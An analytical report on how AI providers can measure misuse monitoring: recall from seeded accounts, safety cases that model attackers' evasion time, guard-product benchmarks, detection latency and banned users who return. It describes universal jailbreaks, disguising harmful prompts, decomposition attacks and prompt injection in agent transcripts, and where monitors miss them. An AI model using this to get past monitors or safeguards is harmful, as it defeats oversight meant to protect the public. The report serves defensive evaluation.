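If the monitor catches a share s of n seeded accounts, a 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate on such accounts is

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If the monitor catches 18 of 20 planted accounts, the interval for its detection rate runs from 70% to 97%, so it might miss one such account in 33 or nearly one in three. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. Even if it catches all 20 of 20, its miss rate could be as high as 16%.

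Results for a single type of harm are even less certain. If five of the 20 accounts imitate work on biological weapons and the monitor catches all five, its true catch rate for such accounts could still be as low as 57%. Small trials also make it hard to detect changes in the catch rate. A fall from 18 of 20 in spring to 15 of 20 in autumn could easily be chance.

The formula assumes the accounts are independent tests. If twenty accounts follow the same script under different names, they are closer to one test repeated twenty times, and the interval would be far too narrow.

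### Where testers and real misusers differ

A trial measures recall on the scenarios its designers thought of, in the proportions they chose. For example, a monitor that catches every careless misuser and 40% of careful ones would catch 70% of misusers in a trial with equal numbers of both. If nine in ten real misusers are careful, it would catch only 46% of them. To correct for this, the provider would need to know the real proportions, which include the misusers it misses.

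A tester with a fixed script doesn't adapt the way real misusers do. A real misuser whose request fails can try again, ask other people what worked, or come back next month. And if the provider uses the same scenarios every quarter, its staff will eventually tune the monitor to them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model family, describes how the company used automated search to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for many different requests without changes. In the first round, an attacker using it could complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test. After OpenAI added further mitigations, the figure fell to 0% "for this attack". The improvement is real, but it gives little idea of how the safeguards would do against a different attack. For some of the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*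 (2026), half of the prompts came from an attacker model that the company had not used to generate training data. A provider could similarly keep half of its seeded scenarios away from the people who build the monitor.

A bad result in a seeded trial is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. A monitor that misses half of a set of plain, scripted scams very probably misses many real ones, but one that catches them all may still fail against someone who changes tactics. To test for that, the provider needs a red team, people whom it pays or invites to attack its safeguards by whatever means they can find.

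### The UK's five steps

The British government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading models, often before release. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** The provider turns a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that its safeguards must prevent such use. It also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions about them.
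2. **Make a safeguards plan.** The plan lists system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards, which keep them off the service, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-teaming, tests on existing sets of prompts and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess what the provider has gathered.
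4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at release.
5. **Decide whether all this is enough.** The provider writes a justification, shares it with outsiders for criticism, and possibly publishes a redacted version.

The first step is probably the most useful for misuse monitoring. A test can disprove a specific claim like "An amateur who tries to write ransomware loses access within a week", but not a vague one like "We monitor for cyberattacks". The specific claim also suggests which scenarios to plant. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template of questions for developers to fill in.

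The steps include no pass mark, so a provider could follow them carefully and still not know whether 70% recall is good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses which measurements to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk. It summarises a worked example that some of the institute's staff wrote with outside researchers.

### From attackers' time to expected harm

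*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a set threshold. A safety case is a structured argument in which evidence supports small claims that support a larger one. The example concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

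Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a malicious user would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers from the protected model, in any order and with any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model) and plots each red-teamer's fulfilled requests against hours spent. The developer then combines these curves and extends them to cover longer efforts.

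The testers' incentives matter because an unmotivated red team makes even a weak safeguard look strong. The developer in the example pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than the others, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company. It also runs a public bounty programme that pays only for fulfilled requests. Red-teamers may use anything a real novice could get, including jailbreaks posted online.

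The developer tests account bans separately. If it banned red-teamers during the main test, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts and the results would be erratic. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. To determine the size of the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get another account past the identity checks. Experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

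evasion time = time spent getting around the other safeguards + number of bans × time to regain access

A red-teamer might need 40 hours to fulfil 30 requests and be banned six times in the process. The bans would add 24 days if each new account takes four days to get, but only an hour if it takes ten minutes. The same monitor, with the same recall, would therefore be very useful to one provider and almost useless to another, depending on how easily banned users can return.

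An "uplift model" then converts the delay into risk. The risk in any situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people persist before they stop, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who persists for time t. The uplift is R with the protected model minus R with no model at all. (The published formula for R with no model uses the success curve for the unprotected model, which appears to be a misprint.)

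Safeguards enter through p(t). If a person would make Q requests a day with an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. Getting around the safeguards for those requests takes an additional time E(r), so

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

At two requests a day, 60 requests take 30 days. If evasion takes another 30 days, a user of the protected model has the same chance of success after 60 days as they would have had after 30 days without the protection.

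In this invented example, safeguards double the time needed to reach any given point. With an unprotected model, the chance of success after 15 days is 0.5%.

| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Success with no model | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 60 days | 30 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 120 days | 10 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
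| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.6** | **3.7** | **1.4** |

The unprotected model adds 3.1 successful attacks a year and the protected one adds 0.8. Safeguards that only slow everyone down therefore remove about three-quarters of the added risk, because most people give up early. This result is more useful than "the monitor catches 80% of harmful requests", because a monitor with that catch rate could delay an attacker by a month or by an afternoon.

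The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month if its risk forecast rises towards the threshold. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold, because people still needed time to make progress. They leave open how to handle harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

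### Do the assumptions hold?

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose each one to overstate the risk. This works better for some assumptions than for others.

The model takes the number of attempts as fixed, but a more capable AI model or a well-publicised jailbreak could attract people who would never otherwise have tried. Expected harm is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage per success, so if experts guess ten attempts a year and the truth is 100, the estimate is ten times too low. For harms that have rarely or never happened, a tenfold error in either number seems quite possible.

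The model assumes that people make the same requests in the same order and that safeguards only slow them down. In reality, a warning email might scare a novice off altogether, which would make monitoring more valuable than the model implies. But a blocked user could also take the hardest requests to a competitor's AI model and use the original one for the rest.

Attempts are also assumed to be independent. This assumption matters most for the worst years, when many people may succeed with the same trick. It matters less for the average number of successes, because expected successes add up whether or not the attempts are related. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, the evasion time falls for everyone who reads about it, so the old curves no longer apply.

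Results for GPT-5.6 suggest how low those curves can be. According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more after the company had fixed the reported ones. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier results. Real attackers have none of these, so the same search would normally take them longer. But if one jailbreak works for every request, an attacker spends most of the evasion time at the start. Further delay then has to come from bans or from how quickly OpenAI fixes the jailbreak, and an account monitor that never detects the attacker contributes to neither.

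Many steps in the safety case also rest on "expert assessment", including whether the requests are representative and whether the uplift model's inputs are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but consider it better than no model. That seems fair if a provider publishes its inputs, so that someone who expects 100 attempts a year instead of ten can change the number and see how the result changes.

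### Testing products from the market

Outsiders can run simpler tests on monitoring software that anyone can obtain. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five products that check messages to AI models. Their benchmark, BELLS, contains 330 benign prompts, 330 borderline ones and 330 openly harmful ones. The harmful prompts cover 11 categories, with 30 in each. They also created more than 5,000 additional prompts by disguising the originals with known jailbreak methods. For comparison, they asked general-purpose models to label each prompt as harmful or benign.

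| System | Openly harmful prompts detected | Disguised harmful prompts detected | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general model) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general model) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

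The study's summary table reverses the headings of its two detection columns. This must be a mistake, because the study's breakdown by category gives LLM Guard a detection rate of 0% for most kinds of openly harmful prompts.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard seem to detect the form of a jailbreak rather than the harm in a request. Mariaccia and colleagues concede that these products focus on jailbreaks, but argue that a real misuse filter has to detect both. A provider that tested such a product only with well-known jailbreaks would get a misleadingly good result. Seeded accounts should therefore also make harmful requests directly, without a jailbreak.

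The benchmark's overall score can hide poor detection because it combines everything into one number. It gives a quarter of the weight to each detection rate and half to avoiding false positives. LLM Guard scores 0.70 out of 1 although it misses nearly every openly harmful prompt, and a monitor that never flagged anything would score 0.50.

The false positive rates are per message, so the chance of falsely flagging an account rises with the number of messages it sends. At GPT-4's rate of 1.5%, a customer who sends 100 benign messages has about a 78% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

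Even the best systems did badly on some categories. GPT-4 detected every prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons but only 30% of those about "expert advice", such as medical or legal questions. Its criteria for harm may not have covered those prompts. Low recall can mean that the monitor is weak or that its builders and testers disagree about what counts as misuse.

Models also sometimes answer prompts that they classify as harmful. In a separate test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A provider should therefore record separately whether the model refused and whether the monitor flagged the request.

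The tests date from early 2025, so the ranking is out of date. They cover single text messages and don't measure how well the systems detect patterns across an account. Mariaccia and colleagues could not test the in-house monitoring systems of the main AI companies, such as Anthropic. They noted that no public evaluation of those systems existed and called this an important limitation for judging how well misuse detection works.

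### Monitor figures in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI now fills part of that gap itself with recall figures for its GPT-5.6 monitor. The test set includes borderline production conversations, which probably make recall look worse than it would be on typical misuse. It also includes cases from OpenAI's investigators, which may make recall look better because the company had already found them.

OpenAI also breaks the figures down by what the monitor checked.

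| | User's prompt | Model's answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall detection rates are higher than either check's own rate, so OpenAI presumably counts a conversation as caught if either check flags it. If the two checks ran on the same conversations and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss about 1.3% of the biology cases and 5% of the cybersecurity cases. They miss 5.2% and 19.4%, roughly four times as many, because they tend to miss the same conversations. The same kind of overlap makes capture-recapture estimates too optimistic.

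These figures come without a false positive rate or the size of the test set. If the biology set had 100 cases, the confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%. OpenAI also reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. It acknowledges that this can get in the way of harmless users, but without a precision figure nobody can tell how much of the additional blocking affects those users.

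In another test, red-teamers attempted six new tasks that stand in for work on novel biological threats, and the safeguards achieved an "early" recall of 93.5% on the key prompts. This is closer to a seeded trial because people were actively pursuing a goal, but it still measures recall by prompt. It doesn't show how soon, if ever, the provider would ban someone who gets seven useful answers for every 93 blocked ones.

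The most informative pair of figures comes from BioTIER, a test used by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that the test contains benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card gives the results for two models with their safeguards on.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
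| Refused, of benign requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra is clearly safer by the first measure, but its refusals are less reliable evidence of misuse. If 1% of biology requests were harmful and the test prompts were typical of real ones, about 40% of the requests Sol refused would be harmful, compared with 15% for Astra. More mistaken refusals may be acceptable when the risk is biological weapons, but a provider shouldn't give Astra's refusals as much weight as Sol's when scoring accounts. The figures include refusals by the model as well as blocks by the monitor, so they don't measure monitoring directly.

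SecureBio has also shown why it helps to test each layer separately. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on versions of the same model with different safeguards switched on. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request in a test about evading screening. With the separate biology classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused, unlike previous models. SecureBio reported this, and before the public launch on November 17, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Testing only the complete system would have missed the fault because the classifiers masked it.

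A provider could test account monitoring the same way. It could run a copy of the service with the classifiers that block answers turned off, and check whether the account analysis still flags the planted accounts. If the flags disappear, the account analysis was only repeating what the classifiers had already found.

### Planting complaints

Some flags start with outside reports, and a provider's monitoring is weaker if nobody acts on them. In a small seeded trial of this channel, CCDH sent 20 reports through OpenAI's reporting form and got no reply to 19 of them. The researchers had the conversations with ChatGPT on September 16, 2025, sent the reports the next day, and then watched the fictional girl's inbox for two weeks.

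The single reply arrived after seven days. According to CCDH, it included no next steps and no indication of which report it was for. If the 20 reports were independent tests, one reply would imply a true response rate between about 1% and 24%. But all 20 came from one account, on one day, about two conversations, so OpenAI's staff or software may have treated them as a single complaint and answered it once. Sending one report from each of 20 accounts over several weeks would have been a much stronger test.

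The researchers could also see only the replies. Whether a report leads to an investigation matters more for monitoring, but only OpenAI could check that. A provider could test this by combining the two kinds of trial. One tester would use a seeded API account to write a scam message, and another would receive the message and report it as a victim would, without naming the account. The provider would then record whether its staff trace the message to the account, and whether they do so before the logs expire.

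## How quickly misuse is found and stopped

Siméon Campos, who founded the French nonprofit SaferAI, has suggested judging misuse monitoring by the average time a provider takes to close an account that is misusing its API. While that average is above one day, he argues, there is little chance of stopping state-backed groups from misusing API models in ways that don't require a large scale. The measure is easy to understand, and publishing it gives attackers little help. But the average leaves out misusers the provider hasn't caught, so a provider could truthfully report a few hours while most misusers kept their accounts for months. Closing accounts within a day would also be too slow to stop some attackers, who need much less time.

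### Three delays

The time from an account's first violation to its ban has three parts. Suppose three providers each take 72 hours to ban an account used to write malware.

| Provider | First violation to flag | Flag to review | Review to ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| B | 1 hour | 70 hours | 1 hour |
| C | 1 hour | 3 hours | 68 hours |

Provider A detects misuse late because its classifiers miss the early requests or its account analysis waits for too many suspicious requests before it raises a flag. Provider B detects the account within an hour but is slow to review it, because it has too few reviewers or they work through flags in order of arrival instead of severity. Provider C's reviewers decide quickly, but the ban then waits for a manager's approval or the end of a warning period, such as the seven days that OpenAI usually allows. A better classifier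 would help provider A but do almost nothing for B or C.

To measure the first delay, someone has to read back through the log and find the first request that broke the rules. If the provider measures from the first request its classifier flagged, the delay will always be close to zero. Logs also cover a limited period, so if the oldest request on file is 30 days old and already breaks the rules, the provider should record the delay as "at least 30 days", not 30. Seeded accounts avoid both problems, because the testers know when the misuse began.

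A provider that publishes the median for each delay should also publish the median total delay, because it can differ from the sum of the separate medians. Suppose three accounts take 1, 1 and 10 hours to trigger a flag, and then another 10, 1 and 1 hours to receive a ban. Both medians are 1 hour, but the totals are 11, 2 and 11 hours, so the median total is 11 hours.

### Counting harmful answers instead of days

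Days are a poor unit for measuring how quickly API misuse is stopped, because software can send thousands of requests an hour. The simplest measure is the number of violating requests the model answered before the provider acted. A provider can also count completed harmful tasks or tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The table shows three invented accounts.

| Account | Time to ban | Violating requests answered | Tokens in the answers | Harmful tasks completed |
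|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing script | 1 hour | 2,000 | 600,000 | 2,000 emails |
| Ransomware writer | 3 days | 150 | 400,000 | 1 working program |
| Nerve agent enquirer | 10 days | 12 | 9,000 | 0 |

The provider did best with the phishing script and worst with the nerve agent enquirer when performance is measured by time. Measuring by requests reverses the order. Neither ranking matches the danger very well, since 12 good answers about a nerve agent could do more harm than 2,000 phishing emails.

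Requests are easy to count, but one request can be a single question or an order to an AI agent that then works for hours. Tokens handle that difference better and suit spam, where more text usually means more harm. Completed tasks are closest to the actual damage, but someone has to judge what counts as completed, and the nerve agent enquirer scores zero even if only one step was missing. To give credit for partial help, reviewers can grade each answer from 0 to 1, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case:

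exposure = sum of the grades of all answers to violating requests

Providers should report this separately for each type of harm, because adding phishing emails to nerve agent questions would produce a meaningless total.

Exposure also shows the value of measures that don't speed up detection. At 2,000 requests an hour, an account that lasts a day can send 48,000. If the provider limits new accounts to 50 requests an hour, it can send only 1,200. Provider B could likewise prevent much of the harm that flagged accounts do during its 70-hour review queue by restricting them while they wait.

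One day on Campos's measure can be long enough for misuse to succeed, but it isn't necessarily dangerous. An attacker with 12 questions can finish in ten minutes, while another might keep an account for a week and get no harmful answers because the classifiers block them all.

### The accounts missing from the average

A provider can calculate time to closure only for accounts it has closed. Suppose ten people start misusing an API on the same day. The provider closes four of their accounts, after 1, 2, 2 and 3 days, and the other six are still active on day 30. The median time to closure is 2 days for the four closed accounts but more than 30 days for all ten, because fewer than half had been closed by then.

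Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They don't know when those patients will die, but leaving them out would make the disease look far deadlier than it is. Survival analysis includes each patient for as long as the researchers followed them. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, works for misusers too:

share still uncaught after day t = product of (1 − d / n) over every day up to t

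Here d is the number of misusers caught on a given day, and n is the number who were still active and uncaught just before. In the example:

- After day 1: 1 − 1/10 = 90%
- After day 2: 90% × (1 − 2/9) = 70%
- After day 3: 70% × (1 − 1/7) = 60%

The share then stays at 60% until day 30. Simple counting gives the same result here, because the provider followed all six uncaught accounts for the full 30 days. The formula becomes useful when some accounts are newer. If two of the six had started two days before the data ended, they would count in n on days 1 and 2 but not on day 3. The last step would be 70% × (1 − 1/5) = 56%.

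This treatment assumes that the monitor would catch the newer accounts at the same rate as the others. That is reasonable for accounts that are merely new, but not for people who got what they wanted and left. The provider should count those people separately and report what share of misusers it had caught by day 30, what share had left before being caught, and what share were still active.

The people who leave can make a slow monitor look fast. Economists have studied a similar problem with price-fixing cartels, which may collapse before the authorities discover them. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (2017), prove that if every cartel has the same chance k of collapsing and the same chance q of discovery in each period, the average duration of discovered cartels is

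1 / (k + q − kq)

This is also the average duration of all cartels, so discovered cartels can be a fair sample. But the formula contains both k and q, so the duration alone isn't enough to estimate each one.

In the API version of this model, 18% of active misusers finish and leave each day, and the provider never discovers them afterwards.

| Daily chance that the monitor catches an active misuser | Share ever caught | Average time to detection for those caught |
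|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 5.1 days |
| 10% | 31% | 3.8 days |

The better monitor catches almost four times as many people as the weaker one, but its average detection time is only about a day shorter. The weaker monitor's published figure would be five days, mainly because misusers don't stay long. It would take that monitor 50 days on average to catch someone who stayed.

Cartel researchers have made this mistake. Earlier studies estimated that discovered cartels had roughly a 15% chance of ending each year, and many later authors treated this as the chance of getting caught. Harrington and Wei, one of whom had made the same mistake, point out that this figure also includes cartels that collapsed on their own.

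If misusers differ, the average duration of misuse among caught accounts can be wrong in either direction as an estimate for all misusers. It is too short if careful misusers last longest and the monitor rarely finds them. It can be too long if many people finish within minutes, before the monitor can catch them. For cartels, Harrington and Wei estimate that the overall bias is modest. A provider shouldn't assume the same about its customers, since a classifier may have almost no chance of catching someone whose phrasing it doesn't recognise.

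### Finding start dates for uncaught misusers

The correction requires data on some misusers the monitor didn't catch. Providers can find them through random reviews of unflagged accounts, a second detector, outside tips, or searches of old logs after discovering a new type of attack. Seeded accounts can also supply uncaught cases, but only for the kinds of misuse that the testers imitate.

Random reviews can overstate how long misuse lasts, because they are more likely to catch long-running cases. Suppose half of all misusers stop after one day and half continue for 30 days. Among the accounts misusing the service on any given day, long-running cases will outnumber short ones 30 to 1. A provider that reviewed only those accounts would conclude that almost all misuse lasts a month. It should instead sample from all accounts opened in a given month, including those that have since closed,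 and follow each one forward from its first violation.

The provider should also group its results by when the misuse began, not by when it banned the account. Otherwise, a better monitor can make the figures look worse. If a new classifier finds 50 accounts that have been writing malware for 200 days, the median time from first misuse to ban may jump for that month. Those accounts were also active in earlier months, but those months' figures left them out because nobody had found them yet.

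A provider with an estimate of recall can make a rough correction without following individual accounts. If it catches 75% of misusers and never catches the rest, half of all misusers is the same number of people as two-thirds of the caught ones. The median for all misusers is therefore the time by which it had caught two-thirds of those it ever catches. In general, with recall r,

median for all misusers = the time by which the provider has caught a share 0.5 / r of its caught misusers

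The share of all misusers stopped within an hour, a day and a month is a better measure than the median time to stop them. If recall is below 50%, there is no median, because more than half of misusers are never stopped. The shares can be calculated at any recall, and a provider that catches few misusers can't score well on them just by catching those few quickly.

### The slowest tenth

Even when it includes every misuser, the median time to stop misuse doesn't show how long the slowest half took to stop. A provider that stops 90 of 100 misusers within an hour has a median below one hour whether the other ten last for two hours or two years. Those ten are likely to include the most skilled attackers. The provider should also publish the time by which it had stopped 90% of misusers, or state that it never reached 90%.

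Fraud by employees shows how long such a tail can be. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers, with a median duration of 12 months. Investigators caught a third of the frauds within six months, but 13% lasted more than three years and 5% more than five. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds of up to six months and $1.115 million for those of more than five years.

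The cost of delay also depends on who commits the fraud. ACFE calculates a typical loss of $6,300 a month for ordinary employees and $20,700 for owners and executives. Owners and executives also take longer to catch, at 23 months compared with 8 for employees. This is another reason to measure exposure as well as time.

Each investigator in ACFE's survey described the largest case they had worked on since January 2024, and only if they had finished the investigation and were reasonably sure who did it. Large cases probably last longer than average, and the survey leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, so the 12-month figure could be too high or too low for employee fraud as a whole.

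Frauds found through surveillance had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 7 for automated monitoring of transactions or data, 12 for tips and 24 for notifications from the police. ACFE takes this as evidence that active detection can uncover fraud up to four times faster. Part of the gap may instead arise because the police are more likely to be the first to notice frauds that the employer's own checks had already missed. The same ambiguity would arise if an AI provider reported how long misuse lasted before detection for each source of flag, but the accounts discovered through outside tips would at least show how long misuse lasts when the monitor fails.

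### Deadlines that start at detection

Banks have legal deadlines for reporting suspicious activity, but these limit only the delay after the bank detects it. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a US bank must generally file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one, or up to 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. A bank can therefore meet the deadline even if it took five years to notice a money launderer.

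Even the date of detection can be unclear, because banks usually do more research after they first notice something unusual. BankersOnline's *When Does the 30-Day Time Period … Begin?* reproduces updated FinCEN guidance meant to clarify when the 30 days begin.

Filing a suspicious activity report doesn't necessarily stop the bank's customer. For activity that continues, FinCEN's optional timeline has the bank detect the activity on day 0, file its first report on day 30 and file the next on day 150. The banks' 30 days would be a very easy standard for an AI provider to meet if it applied them to bans.

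The median times for acting on user notices under the EU's Digital Services Act also leave out the time before anyone noticed the problem. OpenAI reports a median of "0 hours" if it typically acts within half an hour of a notice.

### Waiting for late reports

Card companies can measure the earlier delay better because victims eventually report most fraud, but they have to wait for those reports. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a "blind period" between a decision on a payment and reliable evidence of whether it was right. With operational delays, confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer, and fraudsters use that time to adapt.

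The payment company Ant International has published figures on how slowly fraud reports arrive. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted the reports that the company had received by late October about payments made in April and May 2026.

| Time since payment | Share of fraud reports received |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 66% |
| 60 days | 86% |
| 90 days | 94% |
| 120 days | 98% |

These are shares of the reports received so far, so a report that arrives in November isn't counted. This may be why 99% of the reports of April fraud took 148 days to arrive, but 99% of those for May took only 124. A payment from May 31 was only 148 days old when the data ended, so any slower reports of it are missing. Customers may also have reported the May fraud faster.

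If victims of AI-written scams reported as slowly as these payment customers, about a third of their reports would arrive after an AI provider with 30-day retention had deleted the conversation. A provider that published its figures immediately after each half-year would also miss many of the slowest cases from the last few months, so it should update old figures as new cases come in.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes between evidence that is only late and evidence that depends on the model's own decisions. If delays are unrelated to the model or to the true answer, an estimate is out of date but otherwise sound. If people look only at cases the model selected, the estimate stays biased however long they wait. A provider that investigates only flagged accounts has this bias, so random reviews matter for measuring latency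 as well as recall.

### Flags that come too early

Monitors can also flag a conversation too soon. In October 2026, University of Oxford researchers Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi published *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, which tests whether monitors flag conversations at the right moment. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, which the researchers call a decomposition attack. In others, the user is innocent, but a hidden instruction in a web page or email hijacks the agent (a prompt injection). The collection also includes harmless conversations and versions in which the agent refuses.

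Each harmful transcript has a labelled "harm window". It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one 72-message example, the user wants to steal passwords from a company's employees. The agent drafts a fake security email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window, so a first flag at message 1 or message 71 scores zero.

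Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations. The table shows results for four monitors that run on Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: flagged | Decomposition: flagged in the window | Injection: flagged | Injection: flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
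| Agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | – |
| Agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotes that another model call picked out | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judges the whole conversation has the best recall on decomposition attacks but the worst timing of the four. It flagged 57% of the harmful transcripts before the window opened. It also fails on injections because it reacts to the malicious instruction even in the harmless versions, where the agent ignores it.

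Monitors lost almost all their credit on decomposition attacks by flagging early. Whether early flags are a problem depends on what a flag triggers. Pramod and colleagues assume it ends the conversation. In that case, flagging someone for drafting a company security email would also stop many real IT departments. If the flag only sends the account to a reviewer, an early warning could be what the provider wants. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, only one had no harmful content before it. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the share with good timing by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked.

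Early flags can distort a provider's latency figures. A monitor that flags every customer at the first request would have a latency of zero or less for every misuser. Latency is therefore meaningful only alongside the false positive rate, and a provider should separately report flags that came before the first violation.

The benchmark's figures are somewhat optimistic, partly because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same conversations they used for scoring. With thresholds set on separate data, the share of well-timed flags on decomposition attacks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A false positive rate of 10% is also far too high for an API with a million customers. At 2%, five of the six combinations of attack type and basic Gemma monitor had no usable threshold.

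When the harm starts is also partly a matter of opinion. An AI model labelled where the window opens in the decomposition transcripts. A different model labelled 40 of them and chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. Gemma also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so real attacks may unfold differently. A provider that dates first violations from its logs should have two reviewers independently date them for a sample of accounts, and report how far apart their dates are.

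In some of the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues used to test models as monitors, the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Most of the models still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, and the researchers count those flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. But a provider would probably want to know about a customer who asks for ransomware and is refused, since the next attempt may succeed. The provider could start the latency clock at the first violating request, whether or not the model answers it, and count exposure only from the first harmful answer.

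## Whether banned users come back

A ban closes an account, but the banned user can often open another within minutes. The repeat-offender rate is the share of banned users who come back through another account. A provider can count only the returns it recognises, so the measured rate depends heavily on how well the provider links accounts to people and is not a direct test of whether bans work.

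Suppose two providers each ban 1,000 users, and 400 of them return in both cases.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Banned users who return | 400 | 400 |
| Returns the provider links to the earlier ban | 100 | 300 |
| Reported repeat-offender rate | 10% | 30% |
| Returned users it hasn't recognised | 300 | 100 |

Provider B is much better at recognising banned users, yet its reported rate is three times as high. A provider that never tried to link accounts would report 0%. As long as every link is correct,

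reported rate = true return rate × share of returns linked

If the reported rate rises, either more people are returning or the provider has become better at spotting them.

The rate also needs a fixed time window. By the end of December, someone banned in January has had eleven months to return, while someone banned the week before has had only a few days. The provider should follow every banned user for the same period, such as 90 days, and leave out anyone banned more recently than that.

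A banned user's other accounts are not returns if they were already open at the time of the ban. OpenAI said in April 2026 that when it bans a user, it may also ban their other accounts and take steps to stop new ones. If it counted the existing accounts as returns, a person who had three accounts and never came back would look like a repeat offender.

Some banned users may also come back without opening a new account. A lawsuit covered in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* alleges that OpenAI deactivated a man's account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but later failed to suspend his access. If a provider restores an account and its owner breaks the rules again, that should count as repeat offending too.

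### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, according to authorities cited in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the ban in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it. OpenAI closed the account but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

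At the time of the letter, OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts, including people banned for violent activity, but it failed to detect this user. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary promised that the company would strengthen the system, prioritise finding the highest-risk offenders, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags potential violence. O'Leary did not promise any figures that would let outsiders check whether the system had improved.

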